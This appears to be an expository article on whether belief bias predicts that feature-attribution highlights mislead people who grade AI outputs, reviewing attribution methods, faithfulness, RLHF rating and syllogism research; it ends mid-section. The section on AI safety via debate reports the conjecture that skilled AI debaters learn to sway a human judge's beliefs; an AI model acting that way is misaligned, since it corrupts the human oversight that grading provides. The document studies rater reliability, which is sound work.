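# Does belief bias predict that feature-attribution highlights distort raters' judgements of AI outputs?

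## Belief bias, feature attribution and the people who grade AI outputs

Belief bias is the tendency to judge how well premises or evidence support a conclusion by how believable the conclusion is. Psychologists have studied it mostly with short logical arguments. It might also affect raters, the people who grade or compare AI outputs to produce training data, evaluations or oversight decisions. It might affect them more when software highlights some of the words they are reading.

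Suppose a rater must judge whether a model answered a question correctly from a passage. According to the passage, Australia's parliament sat in Melbourne from 1901 until 1927, when it moved to Canberra. The question is where the parliament sat in 1920, and the model's answer is Canberra, which is wrong. The rater sees the words "parliament" and "Canberra" highlighted in orange because a program has estimated that they influenced the answer most. Anyone who knows a little about Australia connects its parliament with Canberra, and the highlighted words match that association, so the rater may well mark the answer correct.

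### Belief bias and its neighbours

The usual demonstration of belief bias uses a syllogism, an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises. If all birds are animals, and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. A second version replaces birds with cats and concludes that no cats can fly. Both arguments are valid, since anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. Yet people call the bird argument invalid more often, according to González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021) in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, who take the pair from earlier work. The bird argument has a false conclusion and the cat argument a true one. González and colleagues instead attribute the difference in responses to a less believable premise, which can't be quite right, because the absurd premise (no animals can fly) is in both arguments.

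A person's prior belief, or prior, is how likely they think a claim or answer is before they see the evidence or display in question. Relying on a prior can be reasonable, as when someone who wants to know whether birds can fly uses what they know about birds. It is a mistake to report the prior when the task is to say what follows from the premises or what the passage supports. The rater's instructions therefore matter, because a rater asked whether an answer is true can use some outside knowledge, while one asked whether the passage supports the answer should use none.

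Belief bias is easily confused with some better-known biases. Confirmation bias mainly affects which evidence people look for and remember, as when a rater who expects Canberra reads only the half of the sentence that mentions it. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output because a machine produced it, which can happen even when the rater has no opinion about Australia's capital. Anchoring shifts a judgement towards a value seen earlier, as when a rater gives a score closer to 4 out of 5 after seeing a colleague give a 4.

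There are two rival explanations of how highlights might mislead raters. On the belief-bias account, raters interpret highlights in line with what they already believe, so the orange "Canberra" would reassure someone who expected Canberra much more than someone who remembered Melbourne. On the cue account, highlights influence raters for or against the output whatever they already believe, so they would move both people in the same direction.

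### How a word gets its score and its colour

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) treats feature attribution as a function that takes a text of n tokens and returns n scores, one for each token's importance to the model's decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists several kinds of methods for producing these scores. Some delete or mask tokens, some use gradients, and some fit a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one near a given input. Others use Shapley values from game theory or take the scores from the model's attention weights.

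Masking, also called occlusion, is the easiest attribution method to picture. A researcher hides a word, such as "Canberra", runs the model again, and records how far the probability of its answer falls. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes this technique, which needs no access to the model's internals.

Gradient methods score tokens without removing any from the input. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the gradient is the rate at which the output would change if those numbers changed very slightly. A token with a steep gradient gets a high score. But a gradient only describes how the output changes very close to the current input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with one variable, in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1,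 then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives no credit to the only variable.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the whole route from a neutral starting point to the actual input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the model's output, x is the input and x′ is the baseline (for text, often an embedding of all zeros). As α runs from 0 to 1, the expression inside F moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. In the example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is 0.5. The variable's score is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in output. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

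Shapley-value methods treat the tokens as players who share a payoff. A token's score is the weighted average change in the model's output when that token is added to each possible subset of the other tokens. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, choose the weights so that every order in which the tokens could be added counts equally. The number of subsets doubles with each extra token, so programs usually approximate the average. They also need a convention for what the model receives when a token is absent.

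These conventions affect the result. Sundararajan and his co-authors consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs have a baseline of zero, and their actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, because only that input limits the output along the path from the baseline. The Shapley average gives each input half. They concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the more general point that every attribution method rests on assumptions and that its scores are meaningful only relative to them. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A rater could therefore see quite different words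 highlighted in orange depending on which method the interface designer picked.

Attribution scores are harder to interpret for generative models, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive a score, much of the attribution for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", which helps to predict the next word, but if only the English prompt can be scored, the attribution goes to "black". On 120 factual questions, Nguyen found that the model's own generated tokens received 29% of the total attribution and the question only 25%. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading such scores as an account of how the prompt shaped the answer. A rater who sees the highlights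 without the settings that produced them cannot guard against this error.

The last step turns scores into colours. Schuff and colleagues map each score to colour saturation, so a token with a score of 0.5 gets a colour twice as saturated as one with 0.25. González and colleagues marked only the ten tokens with the highest scores for the start and end of the model's answer. A cut-off is easier to look at, but it makes the eleventh token look as irrelevant as the lowest-scoring one. Highlights can also come from models that tag the passages they present as their evidence, or from separate error detectors that mark suspicious words. An error mark may look much like an attribution highlight on the screen, but an attribution score doesn't measure the output's quality.

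### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's "faithfulness", how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process, from its "plausibility", how convincing it is to people. A highlight can have either quality without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it in weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

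They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers. But the highlights would not reflect how the model reached its answers, so an improvement in users' accuracy is not evidence of faithfulness. Sun treats utility, or usefulness to the person, as a separate property alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

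Researchers test faithfulness on the model itself. They remove the words with high scores and check that the output changes a lot, or keep only those words and check that it changes little. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, identify a flaw in a popular version of the test, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. A method that gives higher scores on average keeps more of the text, and can look more faithful for that reason alone. When they equalised the expected number of words kept, no method dominated the test of keeping important words in Llama and Mistral models.

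A rater cannot run any of these checks. The rater can judge whether a highlight is plausible, but prior beliefs can affect that judgement. Someone who expects the answer to be Canberra would have highlighted the word "Canberra" too. Even a perfectly faithful highlight would not help the rater in the opening case, because the word "Canberra" may really have driven the model's answer, and the answer is still wrong.

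### What raters do

Raters' judgements enter training through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out its simplest form in four steps:

1. Raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. If several raters judged the same output, the developers combine their judgements, for instance by majority.
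3. The developers use the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output.
4. They adjust the language model so that it produces outputs with higher scores.

If many raters share an error, the reward model can reproduce it when scoring outputs no rater has seen. But RLHF is only one part of current training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it alongside instruction tuning and a newer method for domains with verifiable answers, and describes preference training as mostly about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

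Rating work takes three main forms: preference comparison, where the rater picks the better of two outputs; correctness grading, where the rater accepts, rejects or scores a single output; and error marking, where the rater points out what is wrong. Real projects mix them. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about AI agents that handle personal information, raters chose between two responses, answered yes or no to whether each one leaked sensitive information or left out something relevant, and described the leak or omission in their own words. Each training prompt had between two and six raters, with a median of two, so if two raters were wrong, there were often no others to outvote them. The interface in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) has raters score each answer for factual grounding, safety and format before they compare answers side by side. It also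 shows them reference notes and the query analysis that the model being trained wrote. Those raters already work with a machine-made aid on the screen, though not with attribution highlights.

We can say that a display distorts a judgement only if there is a standard for that judgement. Coyne distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own views, raters who supply evidence about some fact, and raters who have authority to decide because they represent the public. A rater who checks an answer against a passage is supplying evidence about a fact and can be wrong, but it is much less clear what it would mean to be wrong about which poem is nicer. Correctness grading is therefore the clearest place to look for distortion.

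It's also unclear how much prior belief raters bring to the outputs they grade. Nearly everyone is sure that birds can fly, but few people have any view on the date of an obscure treaty. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often hold no settled opinion and construct one on the spot from cues in the context. When they filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Their argument concerns values more than facts, but if it also applies to facts, many raters have little prior belief for a highlight to agree with and more reason to treat the highlight itself as a hint.

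### Sensitivity and response bias

A display can spoil judgements by making raters worse at telling good outputs from bad, or by making them readier to accept everything. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates the two. Let H be the share of good items that a judge accepts and F the share of bad items that the judge accepts. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

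The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, shares above 0.5 give positive values and shares below it give negative ones. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the judge tells good items from bad, and is 0 if the judge accepts both at the same rate. Response bias, c, measures the judge's general tendency to accept or reject items, and is negative if the judge leans towards accepting. The formulas assume that the judge's impressions of good and bad items follow bell curves of equal width.

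Take an invented rater who grades 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, first without highlights and then under two imaginary displays.

| Condition | H | F | d′ | c | Graded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 | −0.16 | 75% |
| Display A | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.41 | −0.58 | 72.5% |
| Display B | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | −0.14 | 65% |

In the top row, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.30) is −0.52, which gives the d′ of 1.37. With display A, the rater is about as good at telling right from wrong but much readier to accept. Display B hardly changes the readiness to accept but cuts sensitivity by over 40%. Accuracy falls in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them, but they need different remedies. A stricter standard of acceptance would undo the harm of display A but would not restore the sensitivity lost under display B.

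### Where the question came from

Belief bias came into AI safety as a worry about human judges. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate a question while a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Under the heading "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?" they imagine a debater who opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. The opponent's rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not, and because a debate follows a single line of argument, the opponent may have no chance to defend those premises. They think the problem stops mattering much above some threshold of judging ability, but leave open whether people reach it.

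The debate paper lists remedies in case people judge debates poorly: taking a majority vote among several judges, giving better judges more weight, changing the instructions, training judges, and setting aside questions that people judge badly. It notes that studies disagree on whether time pressure worsens belief bias. It also predicts that skilled debaters will learn to influence the judge's beliefs, which would help if belief bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise. All of this is conjecture supported by citations from psychology. The paper's only experiment with quantitative results used an image classifier as the judge, so it did not test the effect of human beliefs.

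González and colleagues applied the idea to the evaluation of explanations. They argued that researchers tested highlights on models whose answers mostly matched what people already expected, so participants could do well by relying on their own beliefs, and researchers would credit the highlights. They add that crowdworkers are likely to rely on their beliefs because they earn more per hour by working fast. That inference depends on the disputed finding about time pressure.

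In their experiments, which changed the ranking of two attribution methods, people predicted a model's output or chose between models. Predicting what a model will output, right or wrong, is a simulation task. Raters who grade correctness have a verification task, in which they must judge whether the output is right. A participant who assumes that the model is correct will often do well at simulation, because good models usually are correct, but a rater who makes the same assumption will miss every error.

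## What believable conclusions do to judgements of validity in syllogism experiments

Psychologists had reported belief bias since the 1920s, but many early studies were weak. Some used badly worded problems, and some asked the same people to rate both the believability and the validity of arguments in one session. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) aimed to improve on these studies in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, and their design became the standard.

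Twenty-four undergraduates each read four passages of about 80 words. Each passage read like a current affairs article, with the two premises of a syllogism scattered among other sentences. After each one, the students judged whether a given conclusion followed. In one passage, the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. These premises imply that some cigarettes (the inexpensive ones) are not addictive, which most people don't believe. They don't imply that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although most people believe this. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, both premises would be true and this second conclusion would be false.

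Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" in the premises reverses which conclusion is valid. This gives four kinds of problem, because valid and invalid arguments can each have a believable or an unbelievable conclusion. Every student solved one problem of each kind, each on a different topic. They were instructed to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer yes only if the conclusion necessarily followed.

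Evans and colleagues ran two more experiments to check whether the results depended on details of the procedure. In Experiment 2, some of the 64 students saw the premises without a passage, and some thought aloud, but neither change made a significant difference. In Experiment 3, with 32 students, the researchers stressed the instructions more and repeated the key sentence at the end. The table gives the share of conclusions that participants accepted as valid.

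| Experiment | Participants | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 | 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 | 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |
| Weighted average | 120 | 89% | 56% | 71% | 10% |

Later writers often quote the bottom row as the study's result. Those figures don't appear in the paper, but they match the average of its three experiments weighted by number of participants.

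On these averages, participants accepted 80% of believable conclusions and 33% of unbelievable ones, a difference of 47 percentage points. They accepted 72.5% of valid conclusions and 40.5% of invalid ones, a difference of 32 points. Believability raised acceptance more when the argument was invalid (61 points) than when it was valid (33 points). This interaction was statistically significant in the first two experiments but was not quite significant in the third (p = 0.067).

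A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so people in these experiments might be reacting to the premise rather than the conclusion. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, reduced this problem by putting a nonsense word in both premises, as in "No beers are krabbers" and "Some krabbers are drinks". Participants had no prior beliefs about krabbers, but they still accepted believable conclusions more often.

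### How belief might get into the reasoning

Evans and colleagues considered several explanations of the interaction, the simplest of which is now called selective scrutiny. On this account, people look at the conclusion first, accept it without checking if they believe it, and go back to the premises only if they don't. This fits the first experiment very well, since students accepted 92% of both the valid and the invalid believable conclusions. It fits the other two less well, because students accepted valid believable conclusions 20 to 24 percentage points more often than invalid believable ones, so some of them must have been checking.

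The recordings of students thinking aloud are also evidence against selective scrutiny. If it were right, students would have ignored the premises much more often when the conclusion was believable. They mentioned only the conclusion on 43% of problems with believable conclusions and 38% of those with unbelievable ones, a difference too small to produce the interaction. Even students who worked forwards from the premises accepted 54% of the conclusions that were invalid but believable.

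*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* (Newstead, Pollard and colleagues) compares selective scrutiny with an account called misinterpreted necessity. On this account, people reason from the premises but misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. When the premises neither prove a conclusion nor rule it out, people fall back on what they believe. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from earlier work, "All flowers have petals, and all roses have petals, therefore all roses are flowers." The premises don't settle the conclusion, but many people accept it because they know it is true. Misinterpreted necessity would explain why belief matters so much for invalid arguments. It doesn't explain why people reject valid conclusions they find unbelievable, and the 1983 participants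 rejected 44% of those.

Mental-model theory describes the reasoning in more detail:

1. The reader imagines a situation in which the premises are true.
2. The reader checks whether the conclusion holds in that situation, and rejects it if it doesn't.
3. If the conclusion holds and is believable, the reader accepts it and stops.
4. If it holds but is unbelievable, the reader looks for another situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and accepts the conclusion only if the search fails.

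With the cigarette premises, a reader might first imagine some cheap cigarettes that are not addictive and some expensive whisky that is. In that situation, some addictive things are not cigarettes. A reader who already believed this does not go on to consider a situation in which expensive cigarettes are the only addictive things. According to a later variant, selective processing theory, people imagine only one situation. They try to find one that supports the conclusion if it is believable, or one that refutes it if it is unbelievable.

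*When fast logic meets slow belief* (Trippas, Thompson and Handley, 2016) describes the usual dual-process account. Type 1 processes run on their own and are generally fast, while Type 2 processes need working memory. On this account, belief supplies a quick default answer through Type 1 processes, and slower logical reasoning sometimes overrides it. A conflict between logic and belief should therefore disturb judgements of validity but hardly affect judgements of believability, which are finished first.

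In one experiment, 45 students judged whether a conclusion was valid on half the trials and whether it was believable on the other half. For example, they might be told that if a child is happy, then it cries, and asked to suppose that a child is happy. The conclusion that the child cries is valid but unbelievable, so the correct answer depends on which judgement is asked for. For this simple form of argument, students made 97% of validity judgements correctly when validity and believability agreed, but only 73% when they conflicted. Conflict reduced the accuracy of believability judgements even more, from 93% to 63%. For a harder form of argument, which reasons backwards from "not q" to "not p", conflict affected both kinds of judgement to a similar degree.

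The authors conclude that people process logic and belief in parallel, and that whichever is simpler in a given problem interferes more with the other. The accuracy results support this, though the difference between the two forms of argument was only marginally significant (p = 0.06) and response times did not show the same asymmetry. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* similarly concludes from inspection times that people notice when logic and belief conflict, and then need time to resolve the conflict.

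### A lower threshold or worse reasoning?

Most of these accounts imply that people reason better about unbelievable conclusions than about believable ones. An exception is transitive-chain theory, in which unbelievable content makes reasoning worse because it is harder to handle. The evidence for better reasoning came from comparing how well people separate valid from invalid arguments in each case. In the 1983 averages, the gap in acceptance rates between valid and invalid arguments is 18 points for believable conclusions and 46 points for unbelievable ones. The difference between these two gaps is called the interaction index, and Hayes, Heit and Rotello (2014), in *Memory, reasoning, and categorization*, explain how researchers relied on it for three decades.

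But the gap can change even when sensitivity does not. Suppose a judge's sensitivity, d′, is always 1. With a neutral threshold, the judge accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones, a gap of 38 points. If the threshold drops by one standard deviation, those shares rise to 93% and 69%, and the gap shrinks to 24 points. This would look like worse reasoning on the interaction index, although the judge can tell valid from invalid arguments exactly as well as before.

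Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that this had misled the field. They asked participants how confident they were in each judgement and used the answers to draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of valid arguments that people accept against the share of invalid ones they accept, at each level of confidence. If belief affected sensitivity, meaning how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones, believable and unbelievable arguments would lie on different curves. They lay at different points on the same curve, so believable conclusions had only made people more willing to say "valid".

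In one of these experiments, reported by Rotello and Heit (2014) in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, participants accepted 86% of valid and 61% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and 68% and 32% of those with unbelievable conclusions. The gaps between valid and invalid arguments are 25 and 36 points, which looks like the familiar interaction. Applying the formulas for d′ and c to the same rates gives fairly similar sensitivities, 0.80 and 0.94, but quite different response biases, −0.68 and 0.

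The 1983 averages fit this explanation less well, since the same formulas give a d′ of 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones. But pooled figures are a poor guide to sensitivity because people set their thresholds differently. In an example from the 2018 paper by Trippas and colleagues, two people each have a sensitivity of 1, but one has a strict threshold and the other a lenient one. Averaging their acceptance rates before calculating sensitivity gives 0.76.

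Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen disputed the 2010 conclusion with a different statistical model, in which belief affected both sensitivity and response bias. Their model fitted the data better. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014) recount in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* that Dube and his co-authors replied with simulations suggesting the model fitted better only because it was more flexible.

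For the 2018 meta-analysis, Trippas and colleagues obtained individual responses from 22 studies with 993 participants, covering most of the belief-bias research that had collected confidence ratings. Their model allowed for differences between people, syllogisms and studies, so it avoided the pooling problem. Sensitivity, on a measure closely related to d′, was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones. Given the data, a difference within 0.01 of zero was about seven times more probable than before. This is good evidence that belief has little effect on sensitivity on average, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect, because the uncertainty around each estimate was about 0.16 in either direction and nearly all the studies used the same 16 forms of syllogism.

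The average also hides differences between people. One of the 22 studies included a three-question test of whether people stop to question an intuitive answer. (If 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days, how long do 5 workers need to make 5? The tempting answer is 5 days, but the right answer is 100.) The 111 participants who got at least one question right had a d′ of 0.91 for believable conclusions and 1.38 for unbelievable ones. The 71 who got none right had 0.55 and 0.49. The second group's reversal of 0.06 is much too small to offset the first group's gain of 0.47, though Trippas and colleagues suggest that such groups could cancel each other out in an average. The result suggests that belief affects the reasoning of people who reason carefully, while for others it mostly affects just the threshold.

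Researchers also disagree about what a shifted threshold means. People may demand less evidence for a believable conclusion, or belief may make every argument for it feel stronger, whether the argument is valid or not. An ordinary ROC curve looks the same in both cases. Stephens and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by showing one group of students only believable conclusions and another group only unbelievable ones. If belief just made arguments feel stronger, they reasoned, each group would adjust its threshold to the arguments it saw, and the groups would accept about equally often. The bias was as large as when students saw both kinds, which favours the explanation that people demand less evidence for believable conclusions. But this assumes that people adjust to the arguments they see. If students kept a fixed standard of proof, the result would have been the same even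 if belief only made arguments feel stronger.

Another way to remove response bias is to use a forced choice. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, participants saw two syllogisms side by side and picked the valid one, so a general tendency to say "valid" could not favour either. The belief bias disappeared. When participants could view only one set of premises at a time, it returned as an effect on accuracy, and they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately than believable ones. Whether belief impairs reasoning may therefore depend on how easily people can compare the evidence.

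A shift in raters' threshold for accepting answers is easier to correct than a loss of sensitivity, which is their ability to tell good answers from bad. To correct a shift, a developer can mix in answers of known quality, measure how much more readily raters accept believable ones, and require a higher score for those. The developer also has to know which answers the raters find believable. A single stricter standard for all answers would leave the difference between believable and unbelievable ones in place. Adjusting the threshold cannot restore lost sensitivity, and adding raters helps only if they make different mistakes. People who all know that Australia's parliament is in Canberra today are likely to make the same mistake about where it sat in 1920.

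### What strengthens or weakens the effect

Time pressure strengthens belief bias in syllogisms. People who had to answer within 10 seconds showed substantially more of it, and made fewer correct decisions, than people with no time limit. Dual-process theorists had predicted this, since a deadline cuts off the slow process and leaves the fast one. But two experiments published in 2009 found no such effect with conditional arguments ("if p, then q"). Time pressure made people draw fewer inferences overall, but disbelief in a premise deterred them no more than it did without time pressure. The two sets of results may be compatible, since the arguments differ, but they leave it uncertain whether a hurried rater would rely more on belief. Hayes and colleagues describe experiments in which people under time pressure became less sensitive to validity and more influenced by how similar the premises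 and conclusion were. So time pressure can make judgements worse even where it doesn't increase belief bias.

The 2009 experiments also tested whether telling people to assume that the premises were true would reduce the influence of disbelief. It did not, although people of higher ability were slightly less influenced.

Ability matters more clearly in syllogisms. In the fluency experiment by Trippas, Handley and Verde, 76 students each judged 64 syllogisms and took a short test of abstract reasoning. Students with higher test scores had a sensitivity of 1.06, against 0.42 for the others. Belief moved the higher scorers' threshold by 0.42 and the others' by 1.06 (the matching figures are a coincidence). The experiment also varied the typeface. Students who read the problems in a small, pale grey script had a sensitivity of 0.51, against 0.92 for those who read them in an ordinary font, but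 the font made no significant difference to how far belief moved the threshold. Changing how text looks can evidently harm judgement without increasing belief bias.

Belief bias can differ greatly with age. *Belief Bias Effect in Older Adults* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared 45 people aged 60 to 78 with 48 aged 18 to 25. When logic and belief conflicted, the older group answered 22% of problems correctly and the younger group 83%. When logic and belief agreed, the older group answered 96% correctly and the younger group 87%. Differences in working memory, enjoyment of thinking and education statistically accounted for part of the age gap on conflict problems.

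This kind of comparison is less informative than it looks, as Rotello and Heit showed with some algebra. Let H and F be the shares of valid and invalid arguments that people accept, with B for believable and U for unbelievable conclusions. Accuracy without conflict minus accuracy with conflict is

(H_B + 1 − F_U)/2 − (H_U + 1 − F_B)/2 = (H_B + F_B)/2 − (H_U + F_U)/2

The right-hand side is how much more often people accept believable conclusions than unbelievable ones, so the difference was 74 points in the older group and only 4 points in the younger group. These differences cannot show whether belief also made either group worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

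Emotional content can weaken belief bias. In a 2011 experiment, participants showed the usual effect with neutral material but relied less on their beliefs when the content was emotionally charged. The researchers proposed that negative emotion makes people examine their beliefs more carefully. Similarly, in work on psychological illness, people with depression and students with high anxiety reasoned better than comparison groups and did not show belief bias. Raters may therefore not be most biased when they grade upsetting material.

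### Judging validity and judging truth

The 1983 task is quite close to rating work in which a rater reads a passage and decides whether it supports a claim in an answer. Students in the third experiment had unusually firm instructions to use only the passage, but they still accepted 67% of the believable conclusions that did not follow from it. So guidelines that tell raters to ignore what they know may not achieve much.

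But many raters judge whether an answer is true, and for them accepting believable answers more readily may be sensible. The syllogism experiments were built to make belief useless: believable conclusions were valid exactly as often as unbelievable ones. Among a model's answers, the believable ones are probably correct more often. If a share p of some group of answers is correct, the threshold that gets the most grades right is

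c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

Suppose 80% of the answers a rater finds believable are correct, compared with 50% of the others, and the rater's d′ is 1. The best threshold is then −1.39 for believable answers and 0 for the others. This difference is about twice the shift that Dube, Rotello and Heit's participants showed, so a rater who shifted their threshold only as much as those participants did would rely on belief too little.

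## How the bias changes with the strength of a belief in everyday arguments

A syllogism is either valid or invalid, whatever it is about, but a rater who checks an answer against a passage is usually reading ordinary prose, which may support the answer fully, partly or not at all. Psychologists call these looser arguments informal. For example, someone might argue that spanking works because sound studies have shown that it reduces aggression. The studies are a reason to believe the claim, but it could still be false. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* that every such argument is invalid by the standards of formal logic, so its quality depends entirely on its content.

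Informal arguments are therefore a closer model of grading than syllogisms are, but experimenters cannot derive an answer key for them from logic, so someone has to decide which arguments are good. For their influential 1997 test, Stanovich and West relied on their own intuition and then checked it against the ratings of eight philosophy experts.

The syllogism results may not carry over to everyday arguments. Thompson and Evans (2012) compared people's belief bias on syllogisms with their bias on two informal tasks. People who showed a strong bias on one task were no more likely to show it on the others. Wolfe and Kurby (2016), in *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, infer that conclusions about formal reasoning should not be applied to informal reasoning. Martin, in *Examination of the Belief Bias Effect across Two Domains of Reasoning*, found belief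 bias in both deductive and causal reasoning, but also found no reliable link between a person's bias in the two.

Given these results, a developer should not use a syllogism test to screen out biased raters, or treat the 47-point gap in acceptance from the 1983 experiments as a forecast for grading. The results are weaker evidence against expecting some bias in grading on average, because two tasks can both produce such a bias even if different people show it in each. Individual bias scores based on a few judgements per person are also noisy, which hides correlations between tasks.

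### People with no firm opinion

Wolfe and Kurby asked students how far they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child and that watching television violence causes people to commit real violence. Students rated each claim from 1 (completely disbelieve) to 9 (completely believe). For their first experiment, Wolfe and Kurby recruited 40 students with firm views on both topics (ratings of 1 to 3 or 7 to 9).

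Each student read 20 one-sentence arguments on each topic, half of them for the claim and half against. In half of each group the reason was irrelevant, for example that television violence does not cause real violence because violent programmes contain mostly males. The students were instructed to judge only whether the reason supported the claim.

Students accepted arguments more readily when they believed the conclusion, both on spanking (p = 0.02) and on television violence (p = 0.008). Belief shifted their threshold for accepting an argument, as it mostly does with syllogisms, but did not measurably change their sensitivity (d′), which is how well they told relevant reasons from irrelevant ones. Sensitivity was low throughout. On television violence, d′ averaged 0.45 for arguments in favour of the claim and 0.82 for arguments against it.

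This left open whether holding any strong view, for or against, makes people worse judges. Wolfe and Kurby therefore added neutral students, who gave ratings of 4 to 6, to their second experiment. Of its 118 participants, 43 were neutral about spanking and 50 about television violence. If strong beliefs impair reasoning, sensitivity should be highest in the middle of the scale and lower towards both ends. Wolfe and Kurby fitted a curve to test for this and found no significant bend on either topic. They conclude that there is no evidence that neutral students judged arguments better or worse than the rest.

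The result doesn't establish that neutral students were equally good, because the experiment was too imprecise to distinguish even a large advantage from none. For television violence, the coefficient on squared belief was −0.03 (t = −1.60). The midpoint of a nine-point scale is four steps from each end, so this curve puts d′ at the midpoint about 0.03 × 4² = 0.48 above the average of the two ends. That would be a large advantage, since typical values are between 0.45 and 0.82. For spanking, the same calculation gives 0.16.

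Wolfe and Kurby treated belief as a continuous scale when they analysed response bias. The more strongly students believed in spanking, the more readily they accepted arguments for it (the correlation between belief and c, the threshold for accepting an argument, was −0.42) and the less readily they accepted arguments against it (0.24). For television violence the correlations were −0.30 and 0.14, and the second was not significant. On a steady trend like this, neutral students would fall between supporters and opponents and favour neither side. They might still have accepted all arguments too readily or too reluctantly, because the correlations describe only how the threshold changes with belief.

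The 173 students in the third experiment all held firm views. They also answered 18 questions of the kind that American law schools use for admissions. Students who scored higher were more sensitive to whether a reason was relevant, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.29, but belief shifted their thresholds just as much. In the syllogism experiment, by contrast, belief shifted abler students' thresholds much less. Raters who reason well may therefore give better grades without being more impartial.

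Neutral students are also an imperfect stand-in for raters who know nothing about a subject. Most people have heard arguments about spanking, even if they have not made up their minds, while a rater grading an answer about an obscure treaty may never have heard of it.

### How much difference a weak belief makes

Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, psychologists at University College London, have run similar experiments with longer arguments and with ratings instead of yes-or-no judgements. Their method estimates how much an argument's rating changes with each step of belief in its conclusion. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025), 112 Americans first rated eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, on a seven-point scale from extremely false to extremely true. They then read a 75-word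 argument for each claim and rated how well its evidence supported the conclusion, from 1 (extremely bad) to 6 (extremely good).

Half of the arguments were good, summarised from an educational website that presents both sides of political disputes. The other half were inconsistent: they gave evidence for the conclusion, then evidence against it, then more evidence for it, without acknowledging the conflict. Participants rated good arguments 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones. Ratings also rose by 0.20 points with each step of belief in the conclusion.

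The 2024 experiment by Deans-Browne and colleagues (152 participants) also included arguments that relied on an endorsement from a politician, celebrity or organisation. The table shows both sets of results converted to points on the six-point scale.

| Difference in rating | 2024 (152 people) | 2025 (112 people) |
|---|---|---|
| One step of belief | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Neutral to one end of the scale (three steps) | 0.98 | 0.60 |
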